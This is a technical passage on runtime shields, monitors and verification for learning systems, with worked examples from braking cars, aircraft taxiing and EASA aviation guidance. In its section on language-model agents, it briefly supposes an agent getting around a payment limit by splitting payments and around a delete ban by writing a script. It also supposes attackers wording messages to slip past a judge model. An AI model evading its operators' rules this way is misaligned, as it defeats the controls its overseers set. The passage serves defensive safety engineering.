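Every agent that follows these rules is safe, and under mild assumptions every safe agent has an equivalent that the shield allows. This does not contradict the result of Heck and colleagues, because the shield here has more information. In the example with places A and B, the agent must split its 50% budget before it knows where it will end up. It can assign 100% to A and 0% to B, or the reverse, which commits it in advance to what it would do in the other place.

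The guarantee holds in the real environment with the same confidence as the intervals, which was 95% in the experiments. The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. When samples were scarce, a shield built from simple estimates often missed the required safety level, while the robust shields met it but earned lower rewards. In one version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so for small risks the proof is much better evidence than the experiments.

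Sampling cannot show that an event is impossible, because an event that never occurs in the tests may still have a positive probability, however many tests are run. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that engineers know which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. Both assumptions exclude very rare events that nobody thought of.

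### Settling unknown quantities during operation

A shield that assumes the worst possible brakes makes a car drive slowly even if its brakes are good. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the shield become more permissive as the system measures its own behaviour.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If B is the strongest braking command, the train is then certain to slow down by at least

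b = (lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ)

and it can stop from speed v within v²/(2b). Take a train at 20 metres per second with B equal to 1 metre per second squared. If θ is at least 0.5 and φ at most 0.1, the shield must reserve 500 metres for stopping. Once measurements have shown that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.05, 235 metres are enough.

An expert proves once, before deployment, that the shield is safe for any constants within the bounds. Better bounds must never shrink the set of states that count as safe, so new knowledge never makes the train's current state unsafe. Because the measurements are noisy, each bound is correct only with a certain probability. The expert specifies how the system may derive bounds from measurements and must also prove each of these derivations correct.

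This takes less computation at runtime than recomputing a shield, but it works only for the kinds of uncertainty that the expert wrote into the model. If wet leaves on the track reduced θ halfway through a journey, the measurements from the dry stretch would no longer give a valid bound. Another version of the example handles the slope of the track, which changes along the route. It assumes a limit on how quickly the slope's effect can change, and loosens each old bound as the train moves away from where it took the measurement.

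### Building the model while the agent runs

When engineers have no model, the method in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) learns one from the agent's experience. It records sequences of actions and results, and merges situations that have led to the same results over long enough sequences. If an action caused a crash in one situation, the shield also blocks it in others that look equivalent, even if the agent has never tried it there.

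The shield treats anything unexplored as safe, since otherwise the agent could never learn. It therefore can't prevent the first crash of each kind. Its guarantee holds only once the learned model covers everything the real system can do, and the engineer has no direct way to tell when that has happened.

In seven test environments, agents with this shield had the fewest training episodes with unwanted behaviour. Compared with ordinary training, the shield reduced these episodes by about 77% in a car-racing game, but by only 20% in a grid world with a second robot (from 6,996 to 5,623). In that grid world, the finished controllers were also slightly less safe than those trained without a shield. Thousands of failures may be acceptable in a simulator, but they would rule out using the method to train a real car.

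Könighofer and colleagues address a different problem, where the model is known but too large to analyse in advance. A robot in a corridor doesn't need to decide where to go next until it reaches a junction. Before then, their shield works out which states are possible at the junction and computes the risk of each option over the following k steps, so it never has to examine states that the robot doesn't come near.

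The calculation may not finish in time, so the robot must be able to wait. A short look-ahead can also miss a danger. With k = 1, the shield would let the car at distance 2 and speed 2 keep its speed, because after one step the car would have reached the wall but not hit it.

In tests of the method on a two-player version of the game Snake, agents did better during training with a shield than without one. But in most experiments, when the shield was removed, their final policies were less safe than those of agents trained without it. Penalising the agents for every blocked action did not fix this, which is another reason to keep the shield after training.

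### When the shield cannot observe the state

All of these methods assume that the shield has access to the current state. In a *partially observable* MDP, the shield receives only an observation that depends on that state.

The most cautious response is to keep a list, called the *belief support*, of every state consistent with the observations and actions so far, and to allow an action only if it is safe in all of those states. If the car could be at distance 2 or 4, it must brake. Updating the list requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how probable they are.

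With n states there are up to 2^n − 1 possible lists, so building such a shield quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, split the environment into overlapping parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and build a shield for each. The combined shield allows an action only if every part's shield allows it. They prove that the agent never enters a forbidden state if the parts cover all the states and their boundaries include every state the agent could move to next.

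For a 10 × 10 grid with traps, splitting cut the time to build the shield from 598 seconds to 55. For a 20 × 20 grid, building the shield took 1,605 seconds with splitting and timed out without it. The paper describes the gain as two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment. In its table of building times, the largest environment with a stated size has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest for which the undivided method finished. Carr and colleagues point out that the agent may break the rule if the model has the wrong set of possible transitions.

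This approach is very restrictive with a neural network, because almost any misreading is possible. If the network could mistake distance 0 for distance 20, even rarely, the list would hardly ever rule anything out.

Scarbro and colleagues shorten the list of possible states with conformal prediction, the calibration method that can also set a monitor's threshold. The perception network outputs a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and the shield allows only actions that are safe for every state in the set. But this probability holds only if the images in operation resemble those used for calibration, and the shield changes where the vehicle goes and therefore which images it sees. For this reason, they leave proving a guarantee for the complete system to later work.

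### Including the sensor's error rates

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring the network's errors separately for each true state. How often the network misreads distance 2 as distance 4 doesn't depend on how often the car is at distance 2, so the measured error rates stay valid when the shield or the agent changes the car's route.

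Suppose the car has speed 2 and is equally likely to be at distance 2 or 4. In tests, the network recognised each distance correctly 95 times out of 100 and otherwise reported the other one. If it reports 4, the distance is 4 with probability 95%. But the 95% confidence interval for each error rate reaches up to 11.3%, and if both rates are that high, the probability is only 88.7%. A shield that requires 90% would let the car keep its speed if it used the simple estimate, but not if it used the worst case in the intervals.

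The shield repeats this calculation at every step and combines it with the known laws of motion. A car that was certainly at distance 6 and kept a speed of 2 must now be at distance 4, whatever the network outputs. The exact set of probabilities that fit the intervals soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the method keeps only an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each state. These limits can be too wide, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but not less safe.

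Scarbro and Mangal prove that the system stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least

(βγ)^H

Here β is the required probability that an action is safe given the readings, and γ is the probability that such an action keeps the system in the safe region. The statement holds with confidence λ, the probability that all the intervals contain the true error rates. In the experiments, γ was 1 and the highest β was 0.95. With these values, the guaranteed probability of staying in the safe region over the 20 steps of the aircraft-taxiing task is only 36%, because small risks accumulate over the steps, as before.

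The next table gives their results for taxiing and for a grid with obstacles, with each shield at the setting that led to the fewest failures. "Stuck" means the shield blocked every action. The last figure in each cell is the share of runs that ended safely.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed, stuck, safe | Obstacles: failed, stuck, safe |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5%, 91.5%, 0% | 1–2%, 98–99%, about 0% |
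| All readings, simple estimates | 35.5%, 15.5%, 49% | 16%, 52%, 32% |
| All readings, intervals | 25.5%, 21.5%, 53% | 6%, 80%, 14% |

Intervals reduced failures in both tasks, but a quarter of the taxiing runs still failed, and four fifths of the runs among obstacles got stuck. In a separate taxiing test, 12.5% of runs with the conformal shield failed and 85.5% got stuck. The belief-support shield blocked almost every taxiing run from the start.

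Improving the sensor matters more here than improving the shield. In a pole-balancing task where each sensor reading almost identified the state, every shield could keep 97% to 99% of runs safe. The interval method was too slow for this task, even though it had only 82 states, so the researchers used a sampling version that lacks the interval method's guarantee.

The model also assumes that reading errors at successive steps are independent once the true states are known. A dirty lens violates this assumption, because it can cause the same misreading ten times in a row. The calculation would count the ten readings as separate evidence and assign a probability close to 1 to the wrong distance. A monitor on the perception network might detect the dirt, but this guarantee doesn't account for its alarm.

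### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for example to run a command, send an email or make a payment. A program can check each call before it takes effect, much as a shield checks an action. The company that deploys the agent usually writes the rules, such as "no payment above $100 without approval".

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the rule refers to. The amount of a payment is a number in the call, so an ordinary program can check it exactly. The limit then holds for every call that passes through the check, whatever text the agent has read. But the rule may not cover everything its author meant. An agent could stay under the limit by making ten payments of $90, or get around a ban on a delete command by writing a script that deletes the files. A shield for a car avoids such gaps by using a model of the environment to predict each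 action's consequences, but nobody has a complete model of a company's computer systems or of the Internet.

Other rules, such as "never send confidential information", require a judgement about meaning. If a second language model makes that judgement, it plays the same role as the car's distance sensor, and its error rate limits the guarantee. If it misses each forbidden message independently with probability 1%, and the agent tries to send 100 of them, the probability that at least one gets through is again 63%. An attacker who can influence the wording may succeed much more often, because the model's error rate may be much higher on messages written to deceive it than on the ordinary messages used to measure it. It therefore makes sense to express as many rules as possible in terms of exact quantities, recipients and file locations.

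### Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar conditions

A shield can help with out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs without recognising them as OOD, as in Bastani's cart experiment. For a car, this works best when the shield gets the distance from a separate source, such as radar. If the shield uses the same camera as the agent, an image that causes the agent to make a mistake may also give the shield a wrong distance, and error rates measured on ordinary images don't apply to such an image.

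The car can also meet conditions that the tests didn't cover. Suppose the shield's model is based on the 10,000 brake tests, all on dry roads, and the car then drives onto ice, where braking fails half the time. At distance 4 and speed 2, the shield still computes a worst-case risk of 11.6% for keeping the speed, but the true risk is 62.5%. The confidence interval accounts only for chance in the tests, so more tests on dry roads would narrow it without accounting for the ice.

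Snow could cause both problems at once by hiding the road from the camera and making the brakes less effective. Engineers who foresee this can build the worst case into the model. For instance, if they know that the brakes may fail on ice but never twice in a row, they can build an ordinary shield without probabilities. A car at speed 2 then needs a distance of 4 to stop instead of 1, so it has to drive more slowly even on dry roads, unless the shield can reliably detect that there is no ice.

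## Combining the methods in one deployed system

A deployed system usually needs several of these methods at once, and some of their guarantees hold only if another method does its part.

| Method | What it guarantees | For which inputs | Main assumption | When it acts | Detects OOD inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | The property holds | Every input in a region | The verifier has no bugs, and rounding on the deployed computer makes no difference | Before deployment | No |
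| Merging neurons | The same as verification, with an easier proof | The same region | The merged network's output is never below the original's | Before deployment | No |
| Size reduction | The smaller network matches the original, exactly or within a limit | Usually every input in a region | Inputs stay in the region | Before deployment | No, and it can remove signs of them |
| Quantitative verification | The property fails no more often than a stated rate | Inputs from a stated distribution | Operation follows that distribution | Before deployment | No |
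| Selection by agreement | Only a limit on how far the chosen networks differ | Every input in a region | Correct networks resemble each other more than wrong ones do | Before deployment | No |
| Monitor with a calibrated threshold | A limit on false alarms, but none on misses | Normal inputs | New normal inputs resemble the calibration data | During operation | Often, but at no guaranteed rate |
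| Range check | The network's output counts only if the input is within stated ranges | All inputs | The ranges describe the region in the proof | During operation | Only those outside the ranges |
| Shield | A safety rule holds, or the risk stays below a limit | Every state in the safe region, familiar or not | The model covers what the environment can do, and the shield knows the state or its sensors' error rates | During operation | No, but it can keep the system safe on them |

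### How removing a neuron can silence a monitor

The running example N and its box monitor show what can go wrong. N's three training inputs gave the box [0.1, 0.3] × {0} × {0}. At the input (5, 4.8), the neurons output (0.2, 0, 6.8). The first two values fit the box, so only the third neuron causes the alarm.

Suppose an engineer now removes that neuron because it never switches on in the unit square, and rebuilds the monitor for the smaller network R. The new box is [0.1, 0.3] × {0}. At (5, 4.8), R's neurons output (0.2, 0), and the monitor accepts the input.

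Both of the engineer's steps were correct, but the proof that R matches N assumed that inputs stay in the square, and only the third neuron revealed that this input was outside it. R happens to be correct on this input, but a larger network could easily be wrong outside the region its proof covers.

Rejecting any reading below 0 or above 1 solves the problem, because everything proved about N on the square also holds for R on every input that passes this range check. The system needed the check even before the reduction, because N's own monitor accepts (1.5, 1.3), which is also outside the square. In general, if a result is proved only on a certain domain, the system needs to check at runtime that each input is in that domain.

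For images, the check has to use something other than pixel values. Torens and Gupta (2025) list altitude, lighting, weather and a permitted area as possible limits for an aircraft, and instruments other than the camera can measure most of these. Robustness proofs are harder to use with such a check because they cover only small ranges of pixel values, and a check that accepted only images within those ranges would reject almost everything a camera records.

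A range check also can't detect a change in how often each input occurs, such as when a broken sensor makes N's readings cluster around (1, 0). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants systems to monitor both the range and the distribution of their inputs.

### Running the shield only where the network can fail

A range check takes almost no computation, but a shield can take much more than the network it protects. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) use a verifier to find where the shield is unnecessary.

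For example, suppose the braking car's network brakes when the wall is at most 5 away and otherwise keeps its speed. With distances up to 20 and speeds up to 4, the safe region has 95 states. Braking is safe in all of them. The network acts unsafely only when it keeps a speed of 4 at distances 6 to 9, because the car then has less than the distance of 6 it needs to stop. The shield therefore has to run in only these four states, and a verifier can prove that the other 91 don't need it.

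For inputs that vary continuously, the method has five steps.

1. A tool called ε-ProVe divides the input region into pieces and samples each one. If it finds no violation, it provisionally labels the piece safe. Otherwise it splits the piece further or labels it unsafe.
2. The verifier Marabou checks every piece that ε-ProVe labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample, the piece becomes unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm joins unsafe pieces into larger ones, because checking an input against a long list takes time. One of the tasks had about 60,000 unsafe pieces on average. The larger pieces may include some safe inputs, which only makes the shield run more often than necessary.
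4. A solver rewrites the list as a shorter logical formula.
5. During operation, the system runs the shield only when the input is in an unsafe piece.

Corsi and colleagues tested this on two navigation tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves across a flat map in one of four directions and must never take a step longer than the distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction. Its network has eight inputs and two layers of 16 neurons. In Mapless Navigation, a robot with seven laser distance readings sets its speed and turning rate. Its network has two layers of 32 neurons.

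They trained more than 250 agents per task and kept the best five. In Particle World, these five reached the target in 91% to 97% of runs and never collided in 100 random trials, but verification found unsafe inputs for all five. In a later test without a shield, their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are shares of runs, even the worst agent had a 54% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, so the lack of collisions in the earlier trials was weak evidence of safety.

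With the shield always on, no agent collided. The shield replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions, but checking every action multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40. The next table shows how much computing time the guided version saved, with times given as multiples of the time without a shield.

| Task | Steps on which the guided shield ran | Time, shield always on | Time, guided shield | Saving |
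|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29% to 45% | 31 to 40 | 13 to 22 | 41% to 65% |
| Mapless Navigation | 1% to 62% | 4.4 to 4.8 | 1.5 to 3.6 | 20% to 67% |

(For one robot the paper gives a saving of 71%, but its computing times imply 64%.)

Verifying each Particle World network took about two hours on a cluster with 160 processors, and the other preparation steps took a few minutes. The speed tests left out the logical formula because it was slightly slower than the plain list.

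The safety evidence has several limitations. The collision results come from the shield that was always on, so the safety of the guided version rests on the proofs. For Mapless Navigation, the researchers skipped Marabou to save time, which leaves only the probabilistic guarantee from sampling. They also typically counted a violation only when the unsafe action scored highest by a certain margin, so a piece labelled safe could contain inputs where that action scores highest by less than the margin. The robot can still hit an obstacle that lies between two of its laser beams.

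Unlike an ordinary shield, a guided one depends on a map of one network's weaknesses, so engineers have to redo the map after retraining the network. A bug in the verifier could turn the shield off where the network needs it. The system should run the shield by default on inputs outside the mapped region, which again requires a range check.

### Why two layers can miss the same failures

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of the failures that matter and a shield also misses 10%. Multiplying the two numbers suggests that only 1% get past both, but this is correct only if the misses are independent. If both layers miss exactly the same failures, 10% get through. In general, for layers that miss shares a and b, the share that both miss is between

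max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

A third layer that also misses 10% doesn't reduce the upper limit at all.

Even a small weakness shared by both layers has a large effect. Suppose 5% of failures happen in dense fog, where both layers always miss them, and each layer independently misses 5.3% of the rest. Each layer still misses about 10% of all failures, but about 5.3% of all failures get past both, roughly five times the 1% expected from multiplying the two miss rates.

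Layers often share weaknesses. A monitor and a shield that use the same camera may fail on the same image. Under EASA's guidance, a protective layer may be required to be sufficiently independent of the machine-learning part. A radar that measures distance separately meets such a requirement better than a second network trained on the same images.

Engineers can measure the dependence between the layers' misses by running all the layers on the same failures and counting those that every layer misses. To show with 95% confidence that two layers together miss at most 1% of failures, they need 299 independent failures, none of which both layers miss.

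The runway study by Dario and colleagues allows a rough check of whether monitors miss errors independently. Its three monitors missed 77%, 80% and 80% of the network's errors, so if the misses were independent, about 49% of the errors would escape all three. The measured figure was 52%, which is close. However, the study used ordinary test images, and the result could be very different in fog or with a damaged camera.

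### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm helps only if the system can do something safer than use the network's output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes two responses: asking a human to intervene, or switching to a safe fallback with reduced performance. EASA suggests providing a traditional backup system and letting the user switch off the machine-learning function when its errors would be distracting.

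The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. A reading outside its possible range suggests a broken sensor, so the system could switch to another one. Hodge and colleagues point out that a car may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a kind of sign it has never seen. A single "unfamiliar input" alarm doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

The alarm must also come early enough for the fallback to work. At speed 4, the braking car needs a distance of 6 to stop. If a human takes two steps to react, the car covers another 8 before braking, so the alarm has to come at a distance of at least 14. A system that relies on human intervention therefore has a smaller safe region than one that brakes automatically. EASA (2026) told a conference of civil aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The human also needs training, clear alerts and a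 workable way to take over. Stopping may also be impossible, for instance when an aircraft is about to land.

False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability, because the fallback that takes over can also fail. Suppose a network fails on 0.1% of inputs, and a monitor catches 90% of these failures but rejects 5% of all inputs. If the fallback fails on 1% of the inputs it takes over, it adds failures on 0.05% of all inputs. The total is 0.01% + 0.05% = 0.06%, which is better than the network alone. If the fallback fails on 2%, the total is 0.11%, and the system is less safe than it would be without the monitor.

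Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and ten images per second, a false alarm occurs every ten seconds on average. If the errors were independent, three in a row would occur only about once every 28 hours. But consecutive images look alike, so when one causes a false alarm, the next ones are likely to as well.

### An order of work

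A *safety case* combines documented evidence with a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hodge and colleagues stress that somebody must approve it before deployment and keep it up to date afterwards. They also criticise researchers who equate a detector's accuracy with the system's safety, since a detector that is right 99% of the time may still miss the cases that cause accidents.

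In a car, one network might estimate the distance to an obstacle from camera images, and a second might use that distance to decide when to brake. Applying the methods in the following order would let each step build on finished work.

1. Define the operational design domain (ODD) in quantities the car can measure, and work out how each network could contribute to an accident. Keep the reason for every limit.
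2. Collect separate data for training, building the monitor, calibrating its threshold and final testing. Withhold one whole kind of unfamiliar input until the end. Keep a record of where all the data came from.
3. Train several candidates for each network and choose among them by test results and, where the networks are small enough, by agreement. Keep the random seeds, the region used for the comparison and the final disagreement scores.
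4. Shrink the chosen networks if necessary, then freeze their weights. Keep the proof that the small and large versions match, the region it covers, and a digital fingerprint of the final files.
5. Verify the braking network, merging neurons only if a current verifier can't manage without it. Keep the properties, the regions, the tool versions, and either checkable certificates or the results of a second verifier.
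6. Measure the camera network's errors at each distance and in each important condition. Keep the sampling plan, which must predate the test, and every image on which the network failed.
7. Build the range check and the monitor for the frozen networks, and set the threshold. Keep the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, including those for the withheld kind of input.
8. Build the shield from a model of the brakes and the error rates from step 6. Keep the brake tests and a list of everything the model rules out.
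9. Test the complete system on the hardware that will run it. Keep the number of failures that every layer missed and the fallback's own failure rate.
10. Record inputs, outputs and alarms during operation, and look for changes. Keep the records long enough to reveal slow ones.

If the weights change after step 4, the engineer has to repeat step 4 and every later step. For example, a monitor built before the network was shrunk may refer to neurons that no longer exist. Hodge and colleagues want people independent of the development team to test the network before deployment. This seems particularly important for steps 7 and 9, where developers may be tempted to adjust a threshold after seeing the results.

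### What aviation guidance requires

EASA's most detailed published guidance is Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. It is not yet binding, but it gives companies an early view of what they may have to show. Several of its objectives match the steps above. Besides checking its inputs, a system should monitor whether its outputs stay within the expected performance and whether its confidence is high enough. It should record these results in enough detail to reconstruct what happened before an accident.

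EASA treats an additional protective layer as a way to deal with the risk that remains when developers can't fully explain a network or fully assure how it was trained. EASA doesn't allow such a layer to make up for an incomplete safety assessment, so a developer can't skip the hazard analysis in step 1 and rely on the monitor from step 7.

The guidance leaves much of the method open. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper on applying it, finds that it offers little help with turning assumptions about operation into requirements for a particular network. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) examine the demand that developers demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. Even ten conditions with ten levels each give ten billion combinations,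 far too many to test one by one.

EASA is still developing its rules for trustworthy AI. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says certified systems may not keep learning during operation. Developers have to retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a documented process, which fits the rule of freezing the weights before verification. EASA (2026) has also proposed an Issue 3, open for comments until August, which adds reinforcement learning, the method used to train most of the agents that shields protect.

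Issue 2 also limits where machine learning may be used. Development assurance levels in aviation reflect how serious a failure would be, with A the strictest. Until there is more experience with the technology, EASA will accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no items at level A or B.
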